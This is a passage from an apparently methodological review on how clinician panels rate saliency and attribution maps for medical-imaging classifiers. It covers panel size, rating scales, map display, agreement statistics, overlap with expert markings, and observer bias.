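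When a prediction is wrong, the researcher also has to decide which class the map should explain. Many attribution methods can produce a map for any class, including one that the model rejected. Maliagkani and colleagues computed their maps for the predicted class, which is the right choice if the map is meant to explain the output. A map for the true diagnosis might look far more convincing, but it would explain a diagnosis that the model didn't give the clinician.

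Ud Din and colleagues found that only six of 51 studies explicitly tested safety, for instance by deliberately including misclassified cases. Filvantorkaman and colleagues used a "curated subset" of five cases that they considered representative. Even careful researchers tend to choose cases that illustrate the method well, so it is better to write down a selection rule in advance and then draw randomly from the cases that meet it.

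The number of cases also depends on how much time the clinicians have. If each clinician rates 60 scans with 13 methods, one of them run in two versions, that makes 840 maps, which take three and a half hours at 15 seconds each. Maliagkani and colleagues asked for only 30 ratings in their main form, and all 21 ophthalmologists completed it, but only four went on to the supplementary form with 20 more scans. They kept the form short by screening out weak methods first, which risks discarding a faithful method because its maps look odd.

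### The panel

Most panels are small. In the studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, panels had between one and 118 raters, with a median of ten, and 65% had ten or fewer. Ud Din and colleagues judged about 60% of the studies to be at high risk of bias, about a quarter at moderate risk and about 15% at low risk. These shares are approximate because the counts add up to 52 for 51 studies.

The first two findings are not independent. The reviewers rated any study with a panel of fewer than ten as high-risk, however well it was designed, so the 60% partly reflects how small the panels are. They borrowed their thresholds from other fields. The minimum of ten comes from research on how many experts are needed for a stable verdict on a questionnaire's content. It is consistent with a finding that about 12 interviews are usually enough for new themes to stop appearing, but neither result concerns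 scoring images.

A researcher can do better by working out how many raters a particular comparison needs. Suppose the same clinicians rate two methods. For each clinician, take the difference between the average scores for the two methods, and let $s$ be the standard deviation of these differences across clinicians. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference $d$ at the usual 5% significance level, the study needs roughly

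$$n \approx 7.85\left(\frac{s}{d}\right)^2$$

clinicians. If $s$ is 1 point and the researcher cares about a difference of half a point, that gives 31 clinicians. The formula is slightly optimistic for small panels, so the true number is a little higher. With the same $s$, a panel of ten could reliably detect only a difference of about a full point. A small pilot gives an estimate of $s$. Such planning is rare: Ud Din and colleagues found just one study that combined random assignment of participants with a calculation of this kind.

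The sample size here is the number of clinicians, not the number of ratings. Maliagkani and colleagues collected 630 ratings in their main form, but these came from 21 people, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other. They therefore averaged each ophthalmologist's scores for a method before comparing the methods overall. Extra scans make each clinician's average more precise but don't remove real differences in taste between clinicians.

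A large panel doesn't make up for a lack of relevant expertise. Although the largest study in the review, with 118 participants, had one of the most rigorous designs, its participants weren't medical experts. Their ratings can show whether people find an explanation satisfying, but not whether it highlights the right part of a lung.

Raters should come from the specialty that will use the maps. If the software is for emergency doctors, chest radiologists can judge whether the colour is on the disease, but their ratings are weak evidence of how an emergency doctor would interpret the map. Jin and colleagues were open to neurosurgeons, radiologists and neuroradiologists, but their final panel was six neurosurgical trainees. They recruited by contacting collaborators and asking participants to suggest others at a local hospital. This is a practical way to find busy people, but colleagues from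 one hospital may well share teachers and reading habits, in which case a panel of six provides fewer than six independent opinions.

A rating study needs to describe its raters' experience in more detail than a job title gives. Singh and colleagues reported years of retinal diagnosis, years of work with OCT (a median of four) and the number of images read per week (40 on average). This was useful because the optometrist who differed most from the rest of the panel also had relatively little experience with OCT. Raters' familiarity with AI is also worth recording, since people with different backgrounds may have different ideas of what a map shows. Of Jin and colleagues' six participants, three could write code and two had only heard of AI.

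If experience is part of the research question, each group needs enough people to detect a difference between groups. Maliagkani and colleagues' three groups of seven were a sensible way to divide a panel of 21, but comparing seven people with seven others can reliably detect only a very large difference, about 1.5 standard deviations or more. Their finding of no significant difference between the groups is therefore weak evidence that experience doesn't matter.

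Readers should be able to tell who was on the panel. The text of Filvantorkaman and colleagues' article mentions three radiologists, but its abstract and table of scores include five.

### The scale

Raters can either score each map or rank several maps of the same image. Only 18 of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review included an explicit ranking. In another ten, the reviewers had to infer a preference, for instance from which method had the best performance figures.

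With ranking, a strict rater and a generous one who prefer the same map both rank it first. Ranking also forces raters to choose between maps when they would otherwise give them all a 3. But one map has to come first even if all of them are useless, and a rank doesn't show whether the top map was slightly or vastly better than the rest. Ranking also tires raters quickly, because they can't hold 13 maps in mind at once, and comparing them two at a time would take 78 comparisons per scan.

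Absolute scores can express that every map is bad, which a hospital choosing software needs to know. Their weakness is that people use the numbers differently. Singh and colleagues' normalisation corrects for this, and two invented raters show what else it removes:

| | Map 1 | Map 2 | Map 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A, original score | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater B, original score | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
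| Either rater, after subtracting own mean | +1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Either rater, after rescaling | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 2.5 |

The correction works perfectly if rater B has the same opinion of the maps as rater A but marks more strictly. If rater B thinks all three maps are poor, however, the correction has turned a 2 out of 5 into full marks. The corrected scores are the same either way, so a reader who sees only those scores can't tell which happened.

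Researchers can avoid the problem by publishing the original averages next to the corrected ones. They can also add a yes-or-no question with a fixed meaning, such as "Would you want to see this map in a report?" This helps distinguish strict raters who like the maps, and will often answer yes, from raters who dislike them. For most studies, scoring each map, ranking the top few and asking this question is probably a better use of the clinicians' time than a single scale.

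Labelling the points on a scale reduces differences in how raters interpret them. Ihongbe, Fouad and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) techniques in chest radiology imaging*, asked participants to rate Grad-CAM and LIME (a perturbation method that fits a simple model to the network's output on altered copies of the image) from 1 (lowest) to 5 (highest). Twenty participants gave Grad-CAM 3 or more for usefulness, which the researchers counted as positive, and six gave it less than 3. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a participant who chose it may have meant "acceptable", "no opinion" or "useful for X-rays but not for CT". The number of satisfied users therefore depends on how many participants chose 3 and what they meant by it.

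A label for every point leaves less room for this. It works best when the label describes something that the rater can see. For coverage of the lesion, the points could be:

- 0: no colour on the lesion
- 1: less than a quarter of the lesion covered
- 2: a quarter to a half
- 3: half to three quarters
- 4: nearly all of it

Raters should score colour outside the lesion on a separate scale. If each label describes colour both inside and outside the lesion ("most of the lesion, with little colour elsewhere"), no label fits a map that covers the whole lesion and half the healthy tissue. Labels based on area don't capture other reasons a clinician may dislike a map, so a free comment box is still useful.

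### The display

An attribution method outputs a grid of numbers, and somebody has to turn it into a picture. Most researchers start by rescaling each map separately so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1:

$$M'_{ij} = \frac{M_{ij} - \min M}{\max M - \min M}$$

Maliagkani and colleagues scaled each map separately to the full range of colours. This gives every map a bright spot, even when the attribution method found almost nothing.

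In an occlusion map, each value is the drop in the model's probability when a region is covered. If one map has the values 0, 0.18 and 0.90 for three regions and another has 0.010, 0.012 and 0.020, both become 0, 0.2 and 1 after rescaling. The clinician therefore sees two identical pictures, each with one red spot, even though covering that spot removes nearly all of the model's support for the diagnosis in the first case and barely changes it in the second.

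One remedy is to use the same colour scale for all images from one method, so that weak maps look weak. Some maps will be nearly blank, and raters will probably mark them down, which may be fair. A single scale for all methods makes no sense because their values are in different units. Printing the highest original value beside each map is simpler, at least for methods like occlusion, where clinicians can understand what the number means.

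A few extreme pixels can make a lesion hard to see on an attribution map. If one pixel has a value of 100 and the whole lesion has values around 10, rescaling leaves the lesion at about a tenth of full strength. Jin and colleagues therefore capped the top 1% of values before they rescaled their maps. The cap can turn a map that looks almost empty into one with a clearly highlighted lesion, without any change to the model or the attribution method.

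They then smoothed the maps with a Gaussian filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbours and gives the nearest ones the most weight. Smoothing helps gradient methods, whose raw maps are often speckled, by merging scattered dots into a soft patch. It does little for Grad-CAM, whose maps are already blurry. It also spreads colour past the edge of a small lesion. Maliagkani and colleagues warn that smoother maps may look more convincing to clinicians even when their relationship to the model's reasoning is uncertain. A study that smooths only some methods' maps is therefore partly measuring the effect of smoothing.

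Thresholds hide everything below a chosen level. If the display shows only the brightest 20% of pixels, every map has the same coloured area. If a lesion fills 5% of the image, at least three quarters of that area must fall outside it, however good the map is. A fixed cut-off value avoids this, but after rescaling it depends on each map's brightest pixel.

The hardest display choice is whether to show negative evidence. Leaving in the blue speckle probably put some methods at a disadvantage against Deep Taylor, but removing it could hide a useful warning. In the one misclassified scan that Singh and colleagues illustrate, a case of drusen, the maps contained more blue than usual, especially the occlusion map. This is only one example, but if wrong predictions often look like this, clinicians could use the blue as a sign of error. Jin and colleagues set negative values to zero for their computed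 scores but not for the visualisation, so the scores and the surgeons' ratings may refer to slightly different maps.

Few experiments measure how much display choices matter. Ud Din and colleagues summarise one by Famiglini and colleagues from 2024, with 16 readers. Class activation maps based on lower-level features, shown in traditional colours, led to more accurate readings than higher-level alternatives, and readers' trust depended on how fine-grained the maps were. This suggests that presentation can affect clinicians' accuracy and trust, but the experiment didn't measure ratings of the maps or isolate the effect of colour. Manz, Baecker and colleagues (2025), in *Do explainable AI (XAI) methods improve the acceptance of AI in clinical practice?*, evaluated maps for Gleason grading, which scores how aggressive a prostate cancer looks under the microscope. They concluded that display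 affects usability, but they didn't test different colour scales, cut-offs or levels of transparency.

Researchers can fill this gap for their own study with a small pilot. They take ten maps from one attribution method, prepare each in two displays (say, smoothed and unsmoothed), shuffle the images and ask a few clinicians to score all 20. If the display moves the average score by half a point, a half-point lead of one method over another means very little unless both used the same display. The original scan should always be visible next to the overlay, as it was for Jin and colleagues' surgeons, because a strong colour can cover the lesion the rater is supposed to check.

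## Measuring agreement among clinicians and with their markings

Researchers usually want to know how far clinicians agree in their ratings of a set of maps. If clinicians have also drawn expert markings, which outline the disease, researchers can calculate how well the maps match them. Researchers can measure each kind of agreement with several statistics, which can give very different results for the same data.

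### Same order or same scores

In the invented example from the discussion of rating scales, rater A gave three maps 5, 4 and 3, while rater B gave them 2, 1 and 0. They put the maps in the same order, but their scores were three points apart on every map. They therefore agree on which attribution method is best, but not on whether any map is good enough for a clinic.

Spearman's rank correlation depends only on the order. It replaces each rater's scores with ranks and compares them. For $N$ maps without ties, where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of map $i$,

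$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

The measure is 1 when two raters give identical orders and −1 when their orders are reversed, so it is 1 for A and B. It can compare only two raters at a time.

Kendall's W does a similar job for a whole panel. If $n$ raters each rank $k$ methods, add up the ranks that each method received to get $R_j$, and call the average of these sums $\bar R$. Then

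$$W = \frac{12\sum_j (R_j - \bar R)^2}{n^2(k^3-k)}$$

W is 1 when everyone gives the same ranking, which puts the rank sums as far apart as possible, and 0 when the preferences cancel out and the sums are equal.

Kappa compares the scores themselves and corrects for chance. The correction matters when nearly all maps get the same score, because raters will then often agree by chance. Suppose two clinicians each call 90 of 100 maps good and give the same verdict on 84. Two people who each said "good" at random 90% of the time would agree on 82 on average. Kappa divides the clinicians' agreement beyond chance by the most they could have achieved, which gives (84 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.11.

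On a scale with more than two points, weighted kappa also takes into account how far apart the scores are. With the usual squared weights,

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average squared difference between the two raters' scores for the same map, and $D_e$ is the average when every score from one rater is paired with every score from the other. For A and B these are 9 and 10.33, so weighted kappa is only 0.13.

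The intraclass correlation (ICC) works for any number of raters and treats scores as ordinary numbers. It splits the variation in the scores into differences between maps, differences in strictness between raters, and everything else, then calculates the share that comes from the maps:

$$\mathrm{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{maps}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{maps}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

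For A and B the three parts are 1, 4.5 and 0, so the ICC is 0.18. The "consistency" version leaves the rater term out of the formula and gives 1. A study that reports an ICC should therefore state which version it used.

| Statistic | When it fits | Raters A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman's correlation | Two raters, only the order matters | 1 |
| Kendall's W | Three or more raters, only the order matters | 1 |
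| Weighted kappa | Two raters on a short scale, the scores matter | 0.13 |
| ICC, consistency | Two or more raters, numerical scores, strictness doesn't matter | 1 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | Two or more raters, numerical scores, strictness matters | 0.18 |

Researchers should calculate kappa and the absolute ICC from the original scores, because the normalisation that Singh and colleagues used would make A's and B's scores identical and raise both statistics to 1.

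### How far the eye clinicians agreed

Singh and colleagues calculated Spearman's correlation for all 91 pairs of their 14 eye clinicians. Most correlations were around 0.5, which they call moderate agreement. The highest was 0.76, and two were slightly negative. The normalisation does not affect these correlations because it leaves the order of each clinician's ratings unchanged.

Each correlation pools all 60 scans and 13 methods, which makes it hard to tell what the clinicians agreed on. Two clinicians could reach a correlation of 0.5 mainly because they ranked the methods similarly, for example with occlusion low and Deep Taylor high, while disagreeing about which scans a given method worked well on. A separate correlation for each method would show whether they also agreed about the scans.

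Singh and colleagues conclude that the clinicians' background affected their ratings, partly because the two clinicians whose ratings correlated most strongly were both optometrists. However, the article also lists one of them, P10, as an ophthalmologist. If the list is right, the most similar pair came from different professions, which counts against the conclusion. The rest of the evidence is mostly about one person, the optometrist with little OCT experience, who was involved in both negative correlations.

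Moderate agreement between individuals can still produce a stable panel average, because individual quirks partly cancel out. If the typical correlation between two raters is $r$, the average scores of two similar panels of $n$ raters should correlate at about

$$r_n = \frac{nr}{1+(n-1)r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the expected correlation between two panels' average scores is 0.93 for panels of 14 but only 0.75 for panels of three. So a second panel of 14 similar clinicians would probably have given the same maps much the same average scores.

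Maliagkani and colleagues used Kendall's W for the 21 ophthalmologists who compared TRAST, Grad-CAM++ and CGFM. They ran a Friedman test, which ranks each ophthalmologist's three average scores and checks whether the rankings could be random. The test gave a chi-square of 14.34, and W follows from it:

$$W = \frac{\chi^2}{n(k-1)} = \frac{14.34}{21 \times 2} = 0.34$$

A given value of W means different things for different panels, because even random rankings produce an average W of $1/n$. It is easier to interpret as the average Spearman correlation between pairs of raters:

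$$\bar r = \frac{nW-1}{n-1} = \frac{21 \times 0.34 - 1}{20} \approx 0.31$$

Random rankings would give a chi-square this large less than once in a thousand tries, so the ophthalmologists shared a preference, though it was far from unanimous. Without ties, two rankings of three methods can only correlate at 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1, so an average correlation of 0.31 means that some pairs of ophthalmologists ranked the methods in largely opposite orders.

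The four ophthalmologists who went on to rate 20 more scans had a W of 0.81. Maliagkani and colleagues warn against reading much into this apparently much stronger agreement. With only four raters, one changed ranking can shift W a lot. For example, W is 0.81 if all four rank TRAST first, three rank Grad-CAM++ second and the other ranks CGFM second. If one of those three had put Grad-CAM++ ahead of TRAST, W would have been 0.56. In the panel of 21, one such change would move W by only a few hundredths.

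Maliagkani and colleagues also compared the methods two at a time on the extra scans and found no significant differences. With only four raters they could hardly have found any, since an exact two-sided Wilcoxon test cannot then produce a p-value below 0.125.

The two reviewers who screened the methods beforehand had a Spearman correlation of 0.755 across 12 methods and variants. Kendall's tau, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.576. Ignoring ties, the reviewers agreed on the order of 52 of the 66 pairs of methods. Both figures are based on averages over 100 maps per method, which hide most disagreements about single maps. The figures therefore show that the reviewers would draw up similar shortlists, but not that they would give the same map the same score.

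### Raters who never saw the same map

These statistics can be calculated only when at least two people rate the same maps. In *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs* (Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026), three haematopathologists rated Grad-CAM maps from a classifier that sorts white blood cells into nine types. Each rated a separate set of 50 maps, so their agreement can't be calculated. The average score for "focuses on diagnostically relevant cell regions" was 4.3 out of 5, and 86% of the ratings were 4 or 5.

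Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge that this design rules out kappa. They chose it to cover as many different cells as possible in the four to six hours each rater had. Yet they also describe the 86% as a strong expert consensus, when it shows that three people were each pleased with a different set of maps. If one rater's scores had been a point lower than the others', nobody could tell whether that rater was stricter or had seen worse maps.

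A small overlap would have solved the problem without extra work for the raters. If all three had rated the same 20 maps, plus 30 different maps each, they would still have given 50 ratings each. The study would have covered 110 maps rather than 150, but the 20 shared maps would have been enough for a rough estimate of the ICC.

### Comparing a map with an expert marking

Take a lesion of 100 pixels and a map that highlights 300 pixels, 90 of which are on the lesion. Together, the lesion and the highlight cover 100 + 300 − 90 = 310 pixels, so the intersection over union is

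$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{90}{310} = 0.29$$

A clinician scoring how much of the lesion the map covers would give it the highest score, because only ten pixels are missing. The IoU is low because 210 highlighted pixels fall outside the lesion. This is one reason ratings and overlap scores can favour different methods, especially if raters object more to missed areas than to extra highlighting, as Singh and colleagues' panel seemed to.

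Some researchers use the Dice score, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Here it is 180/400, or 0.45. Others use cosine similarity, which divides the shared area by the square root of the product of the two areas and gives 0.52. In *Explainable AI for retinal OCT diagnosis*, the thesis behind the OCT panel study, Brar used cosine similarity to compare maps with one clinician's markings before recruiting the panel. All three numbers measure the same overlap, so a Dice score of 0.45 in one article doesn't indicate better agreement than an IoU of 0.29 in another.

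The IoU also depends on the cut-off chosen for counting a pixel as highlighted. Suppose the 90 pixels on the lesion have a value of 1 and the 210 outside it have a value of 0.2. With a cut-off of 0.1, all 300 pixels count and the IoU is 0.29. With a cut-off of 0.5, only the 90 on the lesion count and the IoU is 90/100, or 0.90.

Two other measures avoid the cut-off. The pointing game takes the highest-valued pixel in each map and counts a hit if it lies inside the marking. A method's score is the percentage of images with a hit. The pointing game is fair to blurry methods like Grad-CAM, but it ignores the rest of the map, and large lesions are easy to hit. If the disease fills 40% of an image, a randomly chosen pixel hits it 40% of the time.

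The share of attribution inside the marking is the sum of the map's values on the lesion divided by the sum of all its values. In the example that is 90/(90 + 42), or 68%. A map with the same value everywhere scores the percentage of the image that the lesion occupies, so researchers should report that percentage as a baseline.

Mehmood and colleagues found that 95.1% of the attribution for blood cells lay inside the outline of the cell. This figure needs to be compared with a baseline because the images are close-ups of single cells. If a cell filled 60% of the frame, a uniform map would score 60%. The figure also doesn't measure whether a map highlights the right part of the cell. To test that, a senior haematopathologist marked five diagnostic features, such as granules and nuclear lobes, on 100 images. The correlation between the map's values and the marked features averaged 0.66, and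 ranged from 0.38 for the cytoplasm of one type of neutrophil to 0.89 for the granules of eosinophils, which a pathologist would look for.

Some of the study's numbers are inconsistent. It classes the highlighting as wrong in 1.5% of 3,205 test images, or about 48, but then analyses the causes of 110 such cases. I would therefore treat its exact percentages with caution.

Mehmood and colleagues also asked the raters to picture the regions they would use for the diagnosis and to estimate by eye the IoU between those regions and the map. The raters put it above 0.7 for 74.7% of the maps. People are unlikely to estimate this well, because IoU falls faster than they expect. If two regions of equal size share 80% of their area, their IoU is only 0.67. The raters could also see the map while they pictured their own regions, which may have made those regions more similar to the map.

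### What comparisons with markings have found

*Clinical Validation of Saliency Maps for Understanding Deep Neural Networks in Ophthalmology* (Ayhan, Kümmerle and colleagues, 2021) reports the most detailed retinal comparison. The researchers tested 14 attribution methods and variants on two tasks: detecting diabetic retinopathy in retinal photographs, and detecting active macular degeneration, which shows up as fluid, in OCT scans. Experts had marked the lesions on 81 photographs and the fluid on 73 scans, and the comparison used all of the photographs and 52 of the scans. For each task, the researchers trained five copies of each of two types of network and averaged the maps of the five copies.

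They measured the mismatch with the Dice loss, which is 1 minus a version of the Dice score that works on maps without a cut-off:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2\sum_i R_i S_i}{\sum_i R_i^2 + \sum_i S_i^2}$$

Here $R_i$ is the map's value at pixel $i$, and $S_i$ is 1 inside the marking and 0 outside. A perfect match gives 0.

On the photographs, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad were about equally good and significantly better than all the others. On the OCT scans, guided backpropagation was better than seven methods, including SmoothGrad, and about as good as Deep Taylor and five versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. Ayhan and colleagues recommend guided backpropagation as a starting point. The type of network also had a significant effect and changed how the methods compared, so a ranking from one network may not hold for another.

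These results show the methods at their best, because Ayhan and colleagues left out scans that either type of network had misclassified and set the spread of each method's highlights to match the markings as closely as possible. Even so, the scales in their plots of average loss start at 0.7 for the photographs and 0.5 for the OCT scans, so no method came close to reproducing the markings.

Maps with similar losses can also look very different. On the photographs, guided backpropagation almost always highlighted lesions, while SmoothGrad highlighted fewer lesions and often highlighted blood vessels. Ayhan and colleagues explain that their adjustment made the highlights around tiny lesions too large, which reduced guided backpropagation's lead.

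They also note that Deep Taylor did worse in their comparison than in an earlier study by Singh and colleagues, in which three experts rated the maps, and they suggest that ratings and markings may favour different methods. Their own results only partly support this, because Deep Taylor was clearly behind on the photographs, which Singh and colleagues' raters never saw, but not on the OCT scans.

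An overlap score also depends on who drew the marking. Ayhan and colleagues had to drop two OCT scans because one clinician's markings contradicted another's diagnosis, and they mention that their study neglects disagreement between clinicians. If two radiologists who outline the same lesion only reach an IoU of 0.5 with each other, an attribution map that scores 0.4 is close to the practical limit.

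*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven attribution methods with radiologists' outlines of ten findings, using IoU and the pointing game. A separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings, and their agreement with the first group served as a human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. Grad-CAM fell furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes.

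Part of that gap comes from the maps' coarse resolution. In the networks described earlier, one cell of a Grad-CAM map covers 256 pixels. If a lesion of 100 pixels lies entirely inside a cell and the map highlights only that cell, the IoU is 0.39, even though the map is about as accurate as its resolution allows.

A year earlier, in *Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues had compared eight methods with networks trained to find disease. They plotted precision (how much of the highlighted area is diseased) against recall (how much of the diseased area is highlighted) at every cut-off, to avoid having to pick one. The area under this curve is 1 for a perfect map. For pneumothorax, or air around the lung, the eight methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a network trained on outlines scored 0.404. For pneumonia,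 they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, while a network trained to draw boxes around the disease scored 0.596.

A hospital that wants software to outline disease should therefore use a network trained to do that. But the comparison doesn't show that the attribution maps misrepresented their classifiers, because a classifier may need only one corner of an opacity to choose a label.

Later work has not found one method that performs best across tasks. Yavari, Schmoll and colleagues (2026), in *Applicability study of AI attribution methods for ophthalmic image classification*, cite a study of early oesophageal cancer in which a simple saliency method matched experts' markings better than four others, including guided backpropagation. In their own experiments, three methods gave markedly different maps for the same retinal classifier. They preferred the newest, AttEXplore, because it highlighted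 clinically meaningful structures more consistently in diseased eyes. Their images had no pixel-level markings, so they judged this by looking at the maps, and their result can't be compared with Ayhan and colleagues' figures.

### When the evidence lies outside the marking

Clinicians can agree with each other perfectly and still be wrong about the model. In the invented case of the classifier that relies on the hospital marker, radiologists would all rank the map that highlights the lung opacity above the one that highlights the metal letter. Kendall's W would be 1 and the opacity map would overlap well with an expert marking, even though the letter map is the faithful one. Adding radiologists would only make the wrong ranking more stable, because they all learned the same signs of pneumonia.

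Ayhan and colleagues replaced small patches of each image with random noise, starting with the patches that an attribution map scored highest, and recorded how far the network's output for "diseased" fell. They then repeated the test using the expert markings as the map. On the OCT scans, both orders lowered the output about equally at first. Once the marked fluid was gone, following the markings worked no better than replacing patches at random, while following the attribution maps kept lowering the output.

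The networks were therefore using something that the experts had not marked. Ayhan and colleagues traced it to the fovea, the small pit at the centre of the retina, and suggest that the networks had learned how fluid changes the fovea's shape. A map that highlights the fovea accurately reflects what these networks use, but its Dice loss is higher because the fovea lies outside the experts' marking.

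A faithful map can also score lower because it leaves out part of the marked area. The same networks often recognised large pockets of fluid by their edges, and the maps left the middle empty. If a pocket is 20 by 20 pixels and the map highlights only a border two pixels wide inside it, the highlight covers 144 of the 400 pixels and the IoU is 0.36. Filling in the middle would raise the IoU to 1, but the map would then show less accurately what the network used.

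Colour outside the marking can also be a fault. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in radiology and nuclear medicine*, a review by de Vries, Zwezerijnen and colleagues (2023), describes a classifier that screens CT scans for abdominal aortic aneurysm, a dangerous widening of the body's main artery. Its maps highlighted the inside of the aorta, as a radiologist would hope, but also the vertebra, both in patients with an aneurysm and in those without. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the model may be biased or poorly trained, that the vertebra may be a confounder, or that the attribution method may be adding irrelevant features. The maps' overlap with a marking of the aorta would be the same in each case. To narrow down the cause, a researcher could cover the vertebra and check whether the classifier's output changes.

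## Observer bias in ratings and how to control it

A radiologist rating those aorta maps will probably give a lower score for colour on the vertebra, whether the model or the attribution method is at fault. This observer bias comes from the rater's expectations. Other kinds come from what raters know about the case, their stake in the result, and how the maps were prepared.

### Raters who have already found the lesion

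An eye clinician usually spots a large swelling on an OCT scan within seconds. The clinician then rates the attribution map by whether it highlights that swelling, regardless of what the model used. In *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, physicians tried a tool that scores disease severity on X-rays. They liked being able to switch the attribution map on and off because it helped them check how consistently the tool picked out the features they thought important.

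Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that fits an existing belief. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) measured it in 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they assessed the same images again, this time with an estimate from a real AI model and coloured dots on the cells it had detected.

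The analysis covered cases in which the expert was more than five percentage points off both times. It calculated how strongly the final estimate followed the expert's first estimate and the AI's:

| AI's estimate | Weight of expert's first estimate | Weight of AI's estimate | Mean confidence, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of the expert's, wrong in the same direction (78 cases) | 0.25 | 0.60 | 3.87 |
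| More than 15 points from the expert's (139 cases) | 0.47 | 0.43 | 3.24 |

A weight of 0.60 means that raising the AI's estimate by 10 points would have raised the final estimate by about 6 points. The experts therefore relied more on the AI when it repeated their own mistake, and they were also more confident.

The real difference may be smaller than these weights suggest. In the first group the two estimates are close together by definition, so their influences are hard to separate. Rosbach and colleagues also kept a case in the first group only if the final estimate was wrong in the same direction as the other two, but didn't apply this filter to the second group. A simpler measure, which runs from 0 (the expert ignored the AI) to 1 (the expert adopted its estimate), averaged 0.55 in the first group and 0.49 in the second.

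Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Under time pressure, the experts' preference for advice that matched their own estimate weakened slightly, but they followed the AI more overall. Rushing raters is therefore a poor way to control confirmation bias, because they may accept more of what the AI shows them.

The experiment supports the mechanism, but we can't use it to estimate how many points the mechanism adds to a rating, because accepting a number is a different task from rating a map. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* discusses confirmation bias in AI-assisted breast imaging, but notes that there is little direct evidence from radiology on the cognitive biases it describes.

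Experts can also find a medical explanation for highlights in unexpected places. De Vries and colleagues describe a CT study of lung cancer whose researchers suggested that the highlights around a tumour marked microscopic disease. CT can't show anything that small, and de Vries and colleagues think the coarse resolution of Grad-CAM is the more likely cause.

### Raters who know the AI's diagnosis

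If the word "drusen" appears above a scan, the rater looks for drusen and expects the map to highlight them. Raters may also judge the diagnosis instead of the map, giving the map a high score when they agree with the diagnosis.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, tested something similar with 54 people who were not recruited as clinicians. Participants played the role of quality testers at a company that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with the model's predictions and attribution maps, then rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend the model for sale. With plain gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound model and 1 for a model trained on partly wrong labels. Participants mostly based their ratings on the predicted breeds. The maps could hardly have helped them, because in separate tests the maps looked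 much the same when the model was trained on wrong labels.

A third model had learned to recognise the background instead of the animal. Most participants noticed that its maps highlighted the wrong place. Yet they rejected it less firmly, with a median rating of 2, and some still recommended it. They seem to have given more weight to a wrong label than to a suspicious map.

Suggested labels also influence radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories, the standard scores for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The radiologists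 weren't rating maps, but a suggested label that can change how they read an image can presumably also change where they expect a map to be coloured.

Hiding the label makes it easier to see how much an explanation conveys by itself. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested several types of visual explanation, including Grad-CAM, with nearly 1,000 lay participants. When participants saw one prediction with its explanation, they found 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing. In another task, they saw four predictions for the same image, each with its explanation but without class names, and had to pick the correct one. They were right about 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. So the explanations contained some useful information, but much less than people's reactions to single examples would suggest.

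### Maps that look smooth and coherent

Many lesions are compact, so a compact patch of colour looks like a finding and scattered dots look like noise. Smoothing a map may therefore raise its rating without adding any information about the model.

Little direct evidence shows how much this affects clinicians' ratings, and Maliagkani and colleagues didn't test their warning about it. *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, a study of software that recognises genetic syndromes from photographs of faces, provides an indirect hint. Its participants rated the usefulness of attribution maps and of a second display that showed the relevance of facial regions. The two sets of ratings correlated strongly, and participants used the names of the two displays interchangeably in their comments. They may have responded to a general impression of coloured areas on a face,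 although the ratings would also correlate if some people liked every kind of explanation.

In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations* (2024), each lay participant saw only one of three display styles for all 60 trials. This design keeps raters from marking down a speckled display because it looks worse than a smooth one they have also seen, but it needs more participants.

### Developers who rate their own method

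Developers know what their method's maps usually look like, so they can often recognise them without a label. They also know what the maps are supposed to show, and they benefit if their method gets the highest ratings.

The best evidence on how much such knowledge matters comes from clinical trials in which some assessors know which treatment a patient received and others don't. *Expected‐value bias in routine third‐trimester growth scans* cites a review by Hróbjartsson and colleagues, which found that assessors who knew the treatment exaggerated its effect by as much as 68% on outcomes measured with a scale. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports an average exaggeration of 0.23 standard deviations for subjective outcomes, but almost no effect in an analysis that mixed subjective and objective outcomes. *The impact of blinding on trial results* finds that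 assessors who know the treatment may overestimate benefits, though it rates the certainty of its main analyses as low.

Ratings of maps are very subjective. If their standard deviation were one point, a bias of 0.23 standard deviations would be about a quarter of a point, enough to reverse many of the rankings in the retinal studies. This is only a rough guide, because the 0.23 figure comes from trial assessors, who judge patients rather than maps.

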